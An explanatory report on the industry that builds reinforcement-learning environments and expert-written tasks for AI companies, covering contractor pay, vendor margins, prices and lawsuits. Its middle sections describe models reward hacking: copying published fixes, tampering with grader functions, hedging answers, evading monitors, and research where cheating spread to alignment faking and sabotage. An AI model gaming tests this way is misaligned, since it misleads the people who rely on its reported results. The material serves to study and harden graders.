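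Some people doubt that longer lists will capture good work. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the AI company Cohere, told Dzieza and Field that reinforcement learning works best with a single measure of success and works poorly when several values conflict. A rubric for legal advice, for example, can list thoroughness, brevity and caution, but somebody still has to decide how to trade them off.

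### From stop signs to legal briefs

In the early 2010s, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, labelled pictures of cats and dogs for pennies. Scale AI, which became one of the largest data vendors, later had people draw boxes around stop signs for self-driving cars. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (2025) reports that such vendors hired contractors in poor countries for fairly simple labelling.

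Training chatbots required more knowledgeable workers, since judging medical advice takes medical training. Surge AI, a competitor of Scale, paid around $30 an hour for this work. But models trained on expert ratings often only sounded more expert. After checkable rewards succeeded in mathematics and programming, AI companies started paying professionals to write down what counts as a good result in other fields.

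Mercor was still a staffing agency in early 2024, when Scale asked it for 1,200 software engineers. Foody, its chief executive, took this as a sign that the market was changing. Mercor then began supplying experts to AI companies directly.

Vendors told Dzieza and Field that software engineering was still the largest field in late 2025, followed by finance and consulting. Work in these fields is valuable, and much of it is checkable. Law was also popular, although its answers are harder to check. One vendor, Snorkel AI, had received a request for woodworking.

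Simpler jobs still exist alongside the expert work. Futurism, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes a video editor who spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

### What the work pays

The broadest figures come from AITraining.jobs, a job board that also recruits experts for AI companies. On 5 December 2026, its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with typical pay between $35 and $150. What people actually earn depends on how much work they get.

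The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms by field. Each figure is the median of one platform's advertised rates in November and early December 2026:

| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
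| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Pay can depend more on the platform than on the profession. A finance specialist might find work paying $18 on one site and $180 on another, although the jobs probably differ in difficulty and required experience.

In law, medicine and finance combined, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour, 25 times Welo Data's $12. AITraining.jobs attributes part of this gap to the two firms hiring in different countries. Among jobs open to people in the United States, the widest gap in this category was still $300 to $24. Only 18% of all the jobs on the site were open worldwide, so an expert in a poorer country often can't apply for a job at the American rate.

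Headlines usually feature the highest rates. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported in October 2026 that recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. A February opinion column was titled *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor has cited rates of up to $200. At the lower end of its range, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* listing offers $50–$60 an hour to postgraduate students, or people with two or three years' experience, for writing research questions and answers.

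We can't tell from these figures whether hourly pay rose or fell during 2026, because they describe different jobs. Total spending grew. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), a summary of a news report, put Mercor's payments to contractors at over $1.5 million a day in November 2025. By April 2026, Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* (2026) was citing a Bloomberg figure of more than $2 million a day. Mercor says that about 30,000 people work on its platform each week. If the higher figure applies seven days a week, the average person gets about $470 a week, or about nine hours' work at $50 an hour.

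Contractors on some projects had their rates cut. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It then invited them to a new project, which workers found was the same job at $16 an hour. Another contractor moved between two nearly identical rubric-writing projects and found that the second paid $8 an hour less, although it also required tasks that the model would fail.

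Cuts like these can result from the way AI companies order data. A company finds that its model is weak in chemistry, buys a batch of tasks from a vendor, and pauses to see whether they help. It may then ask for a slightly different kind of task that takes longer to write. The vendor has already quoted a price based on how long the earlier tasks took, so it either pays the experts less or asks them to work faster.

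How much vendors add to experts' wages is hard to establish. Mercor announced annualised revenue of $500 million in September 2025. Two months later it was paying experts $1.5 million a day, which comes to $390 million a year if it paid only on working days, or nearly $550 million if it paid every day. Mercor could have been keeping a large share of its revenue or very little, depending on which figure is right and how quickly revenue grew in those two months. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team of experts, partly to avoid vendors' margins, so those margins are evidently large enough to matter.

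### A worked example

The labour cost of a task is the hours it takes multiplied by the hourly rate. The hours in this table are assumptions based on the 1.37 hours Mercor's experts needed to solve a task, the ten hours some people spend on a rubric, and one retail specialist's target for writing a whole task, which fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

| Stage | Quick task | Standard task | Thorough task |
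|---|---|---|---|
| Problem, instruction and trials on models | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Reference answer | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Rubric | 1 hour | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Second expert's solution | none | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Review and revision | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Total | 4 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Cost at $50 an hour | $200 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Cost at $100 an hour | $400 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
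| Cost at $180 an hour | $720 | $1,800 | $3,600 |

If reviewers reject one task in five, each accepted task costs 25% more. The second expert's solution is fairly cheap, at 15% of the standard total, and can catch the kinds of faults that Mercor found in about one task in ten.

The cost of building a simulated company is also spread across its tasks. If four people work eight hours a day for seven and a half days, the middle of the range for Mercor's teams, they work 240 hours, which costs $24,000 at $100 an hour. An average APEX-Agents world has 14.5 tasks, so building it adds about $1,650 to each one, more than the standard task itself costs. On these assumptions, the whole test would have taken about 12,700 hours, or roughly 50 hours for each of the 256 experts, which is believable for part-time work.

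The combined cost of $2,650 is higher than the $200–$2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave as the usual price per task. Vendors who sell at those prices must be cutting their costs or spreading them further. They could pay less than $100 an hour, have AI write many of the files, sell the same world to several customers or put more tasks in it. If the world had 29 tasks, for example, the cost of building it would fall to about $830 per task.

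### Keeping thousands of experts honest

A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is hard. Another said their company could earn more if it could produce more tasks of the required standard.

One of the main worries is that experts will use an AI model to do the work. Vendors forbid this because customers are paying for human knowledge. If a model writes the reference answer, the model in training may learn the first model's mistakes.

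Tight deadlines add to the temptation. When the retail specialist's target fell to three and a half hours, she asked two chatbots how to rewrite her task so that they couldn't solve it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result looked AI-generated and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

Many Mercor contractors have to install software that records what they do on their computers. Vendors say they need it to count hours accurately and to catch people using AI. But it also gives contractors a reason to do some of their work unrecorded. One television producer switched the software off while reading instructions, and worked unpaid whenever a task took longer than its target time. A vendor's records can therefore understate how long tasks take, and an AI company that budgets from them may find that the next batch costs more than it expected.

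Having a second expert solve the task is a better check on the result, since it doesn't depend on catching anyone. It works less well if both experts consult the same chatbot, because they may then give the same wrong answer. A buyer could ask for experts to write some of these solutions under supervision, though that would add to the cost.

Recruitment is largely automated too. Applicants for Mercor's generalist job submit a CV, talk to an AI interviewer for about three minutes and take a short paid test. This lets a vendor staff a project quickly, but the vendor then has to do most of the quality control after hiring. Contractors, some mid-career, have complained that managers in their early twenties gave them contradictory instructions and threatened to remove people who worked too slowly.

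### Insecure contracts and lawsuits

Mercor hires its experts as independent contractors. The generalist listing is for a part-time job of 10 to 20 hours a week, on projects that can be extended, shortened or ended early. Contractors get no paid leave, overtime pay or unemployment benefits. Mercor paused one project two days after a new writer joined and cancelled it a few days later. Other contractors waited weeks for a project to start, then hurried to claim tasks at night before someone else took them.

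By early 2026, workers had filed three class-action lawsuits against Mercor in six months. They argue that the company controls their work so closely that the law should treat them as employees. Surge AI and Scale AI have faced similar suits. According to Dzieza and Field, the California claims against Surge include unpaid wages as well as misclassification, and Scale faces allegations of wage theft there. Scale has moved to settle.

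The $16 rate on the Meta project was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor told contractors that Mercor would not actively recruit in those states, but people already on the project could continue at that rate. If courts decide that such workers are employees, vendors may owe them back pay and will probably raise their prices.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that this is project-based contract work, which can be extended, paused or ended at any time as clients' needs change. She said many complaints came from people expecting something more like a full-time job. Her reply addresses the complaints about cancelled projects better than the lawsuits, which are about how much control Mercor has over people while they work.

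Some contractors earn good money. One playwright was making $10,000 a month. But strict confidentiality agreements prevent contractors from describing their projects to the next employer, so it is hard to use the experience to get more work. Often they don't know which AI company they are working for.

### Do experts bring their employers' secrets?

AI companies want to know how work is done inside banks and law firms. Those firms have little reason to tell them, but AI companies can hire people who have worked there. Mercor's contractors include former employees of Goldman Sachs and McKinsey, and others do the work while keeping their regular jobs, according to Slashdot.

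An experienced banker is free to use general skills, such as knowing how to value a company, but not a client's accounts or an employer's own valuation model. Mercor states in its generalist listing that the work will not involve access to confidential or proprietary information. Yet Foody acknowledged at a conference in late 2025 that trade secrets could be compromised, given how much work contractors submit.

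Using fictional companies lowers the risk. Of the 33 worlds in APEX-Agents, 22 contain only invented organisations, and nine place real companies in invented situations. But the scenarios are inspired by projects the experts have worked on, and a reviewer who has never seen the original documents can't easily tell when an invented spreadsheet is too close to a real one.

Mercor has also looked for people who can legally hand over a company's material, which an ordinary employee has no right to sell. TechCrunch found a listing for a start-up co-founder or chief technology officer authorised to grant access to a large working codebase. Mercor said a few people had accepted, but would not give details of their contracts.

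## How do environments go wrong, and what does it take to fix them?

Environments have three main faults: the grader may pass bad work, the grader may fail good work, or the simulated software may be broken. All three feed wrong scores into training. Fixing one fault can cause another, because a stricter grader tends to reject more good work.

### Graders that pass bad work

A model that copies the published fix for an old bug passes every test. Even if developers remove the project's later history, a model with internet access can fetch the fix from GitHub. *SWE-Master* (2026), an account of training a coding model, reports that the model tried to retrieve published fixes without anyone suggesting it. The developers made the environment intercept these attempts and reply with a warning.

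Alibaba's Qwen Team measured such behaviour in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team had already removed later project history from its tasks and cut off the internet wherever a task didn't need it. The model still searched the project's history in 21% of attempts, but with no visible benefit, since it passed 57% of those attempts compared with 60% overall. In 4% of attempts it found material containing the solution, and it passed 72% of those. Closing the known loopholes seems to have worked, but the model was finding others.

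The original APEX-Agents rubrics had a different loophole, which let models improve their chances by giving several answers. Bennett and colleagues call this "scattergunning". A banker valuing a buyout would normally choose either the mean or the median of a set of figures, but a scattergunning model gives both.

Mercor withheld or removed the scores of models that hedged. For version 1.1, it told models not to hedge and built a judge that gives no credit for a criterion when the answer to it is hedged. Its researchers marked 1,407 criteria by hand, using 354 to test the judge and the rest to refine its instructions. The new judge caught far more hedging, but it also wrongly failed 8.0% of good answers, up from 5.3%.

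That increase matters because an attempt must meet every criterion, and the original tasks had about four each. If each criterion had an independent 8% chance of being wrongly marked as failed, a flawless answer would pass only 72% of the time, compared with 80% under the old judge. The true pass rates may be higher, since the hand-marked answers could have been unusually hard to judge.

Loopholes are common in public tasks too. For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks, and confirmed that models could cheat on 331 (18%). The most common trick was to write a program that passed the tests without doing any real work. Because the models were told to cheat, the 18% shows how many tasks are vulnerable but is weak evidence of how often a model would cheat unprompted.

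### Graders that fail good work

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

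In one problem, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the instruction. A programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. In another problem, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once. The instruction describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

Three experts reviewed every problem when OpenAI put the set together in 2024, but they missed these faults. A strong model's repeated failures on the faulty problems drew attention to them.

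OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. In one, the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an outsider's audit that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable as written.

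If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score more than 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so models must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of these have tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix. On others, a model may guess what the test checks for or reproduce a memorized copy of the published answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included memorized information about when the software had introduced a parameter that only the hidden tests required.

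In training, an overly strict grader discourages good work. If two attempts in a group of eight are correct and the grader wrongly rejects one, that attempt gets an advantage of −0.38 instead of +1.73. If the grader rejects both, the model learns nothing from the group.

The Qwen Team found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it solved often. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions. The team used an AI judge to filter out faulty tasks. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on two coding tests and about the same result on a third.

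### Broken tools

Before training models on office tasks, Mercor and the SkyRL team read through an untrained model's attempts at the tasks to find out which mistakes the environment had caused and which were the model's own. They published their findings in September 2026. The slide tool returned no output, even when an edit succeeded. The PDF reader turned each page into a single stream of text, which garbled multi-column tables. Some software packages were missing, so the model spent many turns finding out what it could use.

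A model can learn to work around such faults. For instance, it might stop using the slide tool or repeat every edit to be safe. These habits don't help when the software works, and learning them uses computing power that the buyer meant for teaching professional skills.

The team repaired the slide tool and steered the model towards a different program for reading PDFs. It also made general improvements, such as shortening very long tool results and letting the model retry a badly formed command. Together, these changes raised the mean score of a 35-billion-parameter model from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. The team estimates that a full pass through the training tasks with the old software would have raised the score by about as much. Mercor sells these tasks, but the result doesn't make its product look good, because the faulty tools came with it.

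Another fault showed up only in a trial training run. The team trained a model repeatedly on just 32 tasks, which it should be able to master even if it learns nothing general. The model had much more trouble with tasks whose grader compared files before and after the attempt than with tasks whose grader read the final reply. The file comparison was unreliable, so the scores were too. After the team replaced the comparison software, the model could learn those tasks.

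For APEX-Agents 1.1, Mercor also searched 26,302 attempts for the software packages that models used, and installed every package that appeared at least 25 times.

### Why cheating grows during training

A loophole that doesn't appear in a few hundred trial attempts can still appear in training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so a shortcut that a model finds once in a million attempts would appear about five times. The training software then reinforces the shortcut, because it reinforces attempts that score well regardless of how the model got the score.

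Suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time, cheating attempts pass 90% of the time, and the model cheats in 1% of attempts. The advantage formula gives a cheating attempt +1.71 on average and an honest one −0.02, so cheating becomes more common. Once the model cheats in half of its attempts, the averages are +0.70 and −0.70, so training now discourages honest work. The effect is strongest on hard tasks, where honest attempts rarely pass.

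The Qwen Team observed something similar when it trained a model with and without a monitor that penalised shortcuts. Without the monitor, the model passed 69% of tasks across three coding tests, 40% cleanly and 29% with a shortcut. With the monitor, it passed 61%, nearly all of them cleanly. A company that looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model that cheated more. But the same monitor was also used to classify the passes, so any cheating it couldn't recognise was counted as clean. An AI reviewer regularly read new attempts and added any new tricks to the monitor's list.

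Graders need the same repeated attention. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated the process for 102 command-line tasks. They first moved grading into a separate container that the model couldn't alter. Then one AI agent attacked the grader and another repaired it, for up to 15 rounds. To measure progress, they told a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to cheat:

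| Stage | Cheating succeeds | Cheating succeeds when the attacker can read the grader | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Grading in a separate container | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Later rounds made little difference against an attacker that couldn't see the grader's code, but they kept helping against one that could. On one task, the attacking agent tampered with the function that compared results. After the repair, it made up answers for the test cases, and later it skipped tests altogether.

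The researchers accepted a repair only if known good solutions still passed and a fresh model could still solve the task without seeing the grader. When they dropped all their checks on repairs, cheating succeeded only 7.5% of the time, but the share of honest attempts that passed fell to 71.2% because the repairs that closed loopholes also rejected good work.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said in early 2026 that models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year, but still named it as their top concern. Both can be true because developers may have made models less likely to try hacking, while stronger models are better at it when they do try, and training on a faulty grader can make attempts more likely again. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) found that leading coding models still searched later project history for the fix.

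### Can cheating lead to other misbehaviour?

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught models about certain ways to cheat, either through hints in the instructions or by training on invented articles that described them. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning in coding environments that were vulnerable to these cheats and came from Anthropic's production training. Once the models had learned to cheat, the researchers gave them six tests of behaviour in other situations.

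The models' misbehaviour had spread to pretending to share their developers' aims, sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious people. The most reliable remedy was "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model in its training instructions that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats, but it doesn't go on to misbehave more widely, probably because it no longer connects cheating with bad behaviour in general.

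Anthropic's environments are private, so other researchers had to build their own. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study with open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but wider misbehaviour was less consistent. In one test, a trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One small model did this 65% of the time, although its misbehaviour rate across all the tests was only 12.8%. The largest model misbehaved hardly any more when it learned to cheat from hints.

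Jose and Stastny (2026), at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, report the clearest replication in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. By the end, it cheated in nearly every attempt, and its behaviour on other tests had worsened as the cheating increased. Closing the loopholes prevented this. So did inoculation prompting, although Golechha and colleagues had measured no benefit from it.

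Jose and Stastny then tried inoculating the model in advance with about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The model endorsed this view when asked, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than it did without the documents. Its misbehaviour scores, averaged over ten measures, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

So the spread is real but varies a lot between models. The models in all three studies had some help discovering the cheats, so it is hard to say how often this would happen in ordinary training. For a buyer, closing loopholes is better than inoculation, because an inoculated model still learns to cheat instead of learning the job. The protection may also weaken with longer training, as Anthropic sometimes saw in a separate 2025 study.

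### What a careful buyer checks

Having a second expert solve a task without seeing the answer costs about $140 at $100 an hour. The buyer should also run that solution through the grader, to check that the grader accepts honest work by someone other than the task's author. A single solution may happen to use the same approach as the author's, so *Signed RL Environments* (2026) requires two honest solutions to score 1, and a set of scripted cheats to score 0, before a task is released.

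The buyer should also tell a strong model to pass the task without doing the work. Bercovich and colleagues ran more than 40,000 such trials, over 20 per task. They warn that vendors under pressure to deliver quickly often skip this kind of review. If the model finds no way to cheat, a newer model still might, so the trials are worth repeating as new models come out. Even well-known tests need continuing repairs. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), the latest version of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of its 89 tasks after users reviewed them.

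Reading ordinary attempts can reveal both cheating and broken tools. Nobody can read millions of them, so developers use AI monitors. In Bercovich and colleagues' experiment, a monitor caught 82% of cheats when it could see the model's reasoning and 44% when it could see only the actions. In both cases it wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts. If 2% of attempts involve cheating, the monitor with access to reasoning would correctly flag about 16 of every 1,000 attempts and wrongly flag 49, so people still have to check the flagged attempts. According to *FrogNano* (2026), the most common false alarm comes from mistaking a look at a project's past history, which is normal debugging, for a look at the future fix.

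Finally, the buyer should keep some tasks out of training and test the model on them before and after. If scores rise only on the training tasks, the model may have learned shortcuts or memorised answers. The held-out tasks need different graders, since a loophole in a shared grader would raise both sets of scores. They should also be private. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce a fix or part of an instruction from SWE-bench Verified, which is public.

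There is more public evidence about the effort a full audit takes than about its cost in money. OpenAI had five engineers review each of the 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that an AI filter had flagged, a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took half an hour at $100 an hour, the total would be $71,500, or $250 per flagged task. Reviewing all 731 tasks this way would have cost about $183,000. The filter made the audit much cheaper, but any fault it missed in the other 445 tasks remains.

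## What do AI labs pay for environments, and whom do they buy from?

AI companies pay roughly $200 to $2,000 for a task, about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website and around $300,000 for a convincing copy of a complex application. These prices date from January 2026 and come from small samples, because contracts are confidential and most sellers are private start-ups. Total spending is harder to estimate, since most published totals also include every other kind of human-made training data.

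### The price list

Most of the public prices come from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people, including both buyers and sellers. Kourabi and Patel published the website price in the same month but did not give a sample size.

| What the buyer gets | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 | Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| One unusually complex software task | $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain's interviewees |
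| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| A contract with a newer AI company | $300,000–$500,000 | One researcher |
| A contract for one quarter | Often $1 million or more | One founder |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price | Two founders, independently |

The price range for a single task is the most reliable of these figures, because sources among both buyers and sellers agreed on it. The price of a Slack clone comes from only one person.

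Many tasks can share a clone, which spreads its price across them. If 200 tasks run on a $20,000 website, the site adds $100 to the cost of each. A $300,000 copy of Slack would add $1,500 to each, so the buyer would need many more tasks or several years of use to bring that down. Kourabi and Patel describe website clones as one-time purchases that AI companies reuse for later models.

Exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times the ordinary price, so a $1,000 task sells for $4,000 to $5,000. Exclusivity stops competitors from training on the same material, but that advantage shrinks as their models learn to solve such tasks anyway. One exclusive deal earns as much as four or five ordinary sales, which is attractive to a small start-up, since most have no more than three customers. Kourabi and Patel report that most start-ups sell under exclusive contracts, so some of the prices in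 the table may include the premium.

*The data industry is still immature*, a set of notes published online, repeats a report that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI pay more than $1 million for a single environment. This could be consistent with the table, because if the $300,000 clone was a non-exclusive purchase, exclusive rights to it would cost $1.2–$1.5 million.

### Which way are prices moving?

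We can't tell from public figures whether American prices rose or fell later in 2026. The clearest prices from the second half of the year are Chinese. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅) reported in November, in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), that a recording of someone using software could sell for 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $140–$430), and a recording of a complete piece of work for about 10,000 yuan ($1,400).

These prices overlap with the American range for tasks, but a recording only gives a model something to imitate. It lacks the starting state and grader that reinforcement learning needs.

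Prices could rise because tasks that the newest models fail take longer to write, or fall because of competition between vendors and the use of AI to write supporting files.

Chinese buyers have also become more careful. They train a model with and without one vendor's data, compare the results, and blacklist vendors whose data brings no improvement. A second article on the site, Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), gives a possible reason for this caution. It describes a 5-million-yuan order that was subcontracted repeatedly until the price fell to 1.5–3 yuan per item. Only the first 5% of the items were carefully labelled, and the rest were padding. A buyer who checked only the beginning of the delivery would have missed the padding, so it is safer to check items chosen at random.

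### The sellers

The largest sellers are firms that supply human experts, such as Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Handshake AI. Many began as job-matching or AI-interviewing businesses. One founder told Barber and Denain that these firms' main attraction is that "they have the guys". An AI company that suddenly needs 200 accountants can get them faster from such a firm than by recruiting them itself. The AI company also pays for the firm's supervision and quality control.

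Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its expert contractors and had a gross margin of 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Zhou (周, 2026) in *揭秘Mercor*. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025.

Two thirds of $614 million over 181 days is about $2.3 million a day, which is consistent with the $2 million or more that Bloomberg reported in April. The two-thirds share also means that a customer pays Mercor about $1.50 for every dollar that reaches an expert. At that mark-up, a ten-hour task would sell for $750 if the experts earn $50 an hour and $1,500 if they earn $100. Both prices fall within Barber and Denain's range, though neither includes the cost of building a simulated company.

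Specialised start-ups build the software as well as the tasks. Mechanize concentrates on software engineering, while others copy websites or workplace applications. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of these start-ups in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and only early funding. Larger investments have followed. TMTPost (钛媒体) reports in *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷* that Bespoke Labs, which supplies training data and environments, announced in July that it had raised $40 million across its first two rounds.

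Software companies can help build environments around their own products. A company like Salesforce knows its screens and unusual cases better than an outside developer copying them. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. The terms are private, but Barber and Denain think it likely that such partners often contribute to environments or tasks.

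Kourabi and Patel report that Google has tightened limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes it harder to collect the material for realistic clones of them.

### Why make an environment instead of buying it?

AI companies also build environments themselves, and have recently been doing substantially more of it, according to one founder who spoke to Barber and Denain. One reason is to avoid vendors' margins. If Mercor's margin is typical, a company that hired the same experts directly would save at most a third of its bill. The saving on a $1 million contract would be up to about $330,000, which might pay for one or two people to recruit and manage the experts, while $33 million saved on a $100 million contract would pay for a large department. Bringing the work in-house makes most sense for the biggest buyers.

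Secrecy is another reason. A vendor that receives an order for 5,000 tax-law tasks can infer that the customer's model is weak in tax law or that the customer is planning a product for accountants. The vendor may be working for a competitor that same week. The lab's own staff are also the obvious experts for tasks about AI research.

The coding company Cursor can also build tasks from how customers use its product, which lets it train competitive models without the resources of a leading AI company.

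Buying works better when the need is temporary or the work is routine. A company may need cardiologists for only one quarter. Copying hundreds of websites takes a lot of ordinary programming, which an AI company's own engineers have little reason to do.

According to *The data industry is still immature*, Chinese developers find that outside data is often poor and that they usually do better making environments in-house. Their researchers spend a lot of time building these environments by hand, and internal labelling teams help at large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

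### How the leading companies buy

Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic is often a new environment company's first customer, offers exclusive contracts and sometimes advises on how to build the environments. They believe that it works with more than a dozen such companies, and that it probably wants many suppliers so that competition lowers prices. A crowded market also attracts investors, whose money can let start-ups charge less than their costs. If start-ups are doing this, some of today's prices will rise when the funding runs out.

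Kourabi and Patel believe that, to manage so many suppliers, Anthropic requires most of them to use particular sandbox software and has built a platform for dealing with them. A column in The Information reports that Anthropic has tried many start-ups, and that individual teams or researchers at AI companies often make their own contracts.

OpenAI has a central data team that manages its suppliers, according to the same column. Kourabi and Patel believe that it buys from fewer firms than Anthropic but spends more on data overall, because it is training models for more purposes at once. They report that it has bought hundreds of website clones to train ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a browser. At $20,000 each, 300 clones would cost $6 million. The work of OpenAI's contractors passes through its internal platform, Feather.

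At Google DeepMind, researchers on different teams choose what to buy, and they have mostly bought coding, computer-use and machine-learning tasks. Google owns Docs, Sheets, Slides and Gmail, so it has less need for environments that copy office software. It can also see how hundreds of millions of people use those products. Kourabi and Patel expect Google to train models on this knowledge eventually, but think internal politics is delaying that more than technical difficulty is.

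A vendor can lose customers when its ownership changes. Scale AI had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, before Meta invested in it and hired several of its leaders. Other AI companies then largely stopped buying from Scale because they did not want Meta to learn which data they needed most. Surge, Mercor and other competitors could then compete for much of that business.

### How much do AI companies spend altogether?

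The best-known figure is from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain, among others, have repeated the figure, but it comes from a discussion, and Anthropic may have spent much more or much less.

| Figure | Amount | What it covers | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
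| Anthropic, for the year from September 2025 | Over $1 billion | Environments | Discussed |
| All AI companies, 2025 | Over $10 billion | Expert-made training data | Rough estimate by investors and insiders |
| Mercor, first half of 2026 | $614 million | All its services | Gross revenue in company documents |
| Surge AI, 2024 | About $1.2 billion | All its services | Revenue reported by Forbes |
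| Scale AI, 2024 | Over $1.4 billion | All its services | Revenue reported by Kourabi and Patel |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About $19 billion | Computing for research and development | Projection |

Only Anthropic's figure is for environments alone. A billion dollars would buy a million tasks at $1,000 each, or 50,000 website clones at $20,000 each. Kourabi and Patel count hundreds of websites at OpenAI, which suggests that clones are a small part of such a budget. Most of the money would presumably go to tasks and complex professional worlds.

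The $10 billion estimate comes from *Feeding the machine*, which says that about five companies account for the vast majority of this spending. The estimate is hard to reconcile with vendors' revenue. Mercor's 2025 revenue works out to about $360 million, and adding the 2024 figures for Surge and Scale brings the total to only about $3 billion. Surge had probably not grown enough to close the gap, since Kourabi and Patel put its annual revenue at closer to $1 billion in January 2026. Either the rest went to dozens of other vendors and AI companies' own data teams, or the estimate is too high.

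Even $1 billion spent on environments would equal only about 5% of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026, which is roughly double the 2025 figure. Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI, so environments may take a larger share of its budget, but Barber and Denain still expect computing to cost it far more than environments. This gives buyers a reason to pay for quality, because a cheap task with a faulty grader wastes computing that may cost more than the task.

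### Sales to Chinese AI companies

American vendors also sell to their main customers' Chinese competitors. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. *The $500M Side Door*, in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, explains that this second-hand figure came from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the figure covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for environments.

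Known sales account for only a small part of the $500 million. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese companies. If it earned half of its $614 million in revenue that quarter, its Chinese sales were about $6 million, or roughly $25 million a year. AfterQuery, a younger data vendor, gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. The two companies' sales total about $75 million, which leaves about $425 million for Surge, Turing and other vendors.

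Huxiu's second article puts China's entire core budget for advanced training data at 1–2 billion yuan (about $140–$290 million), which is less than Forbes's figure for American purchases alone. Both could be right if much of the $500 million is spent on simpler labelling, or if the Chinese estimate leaves out foreign purchases. Until someone publishes contracts, $500 million is better treated as a possible upper figure than an established total.

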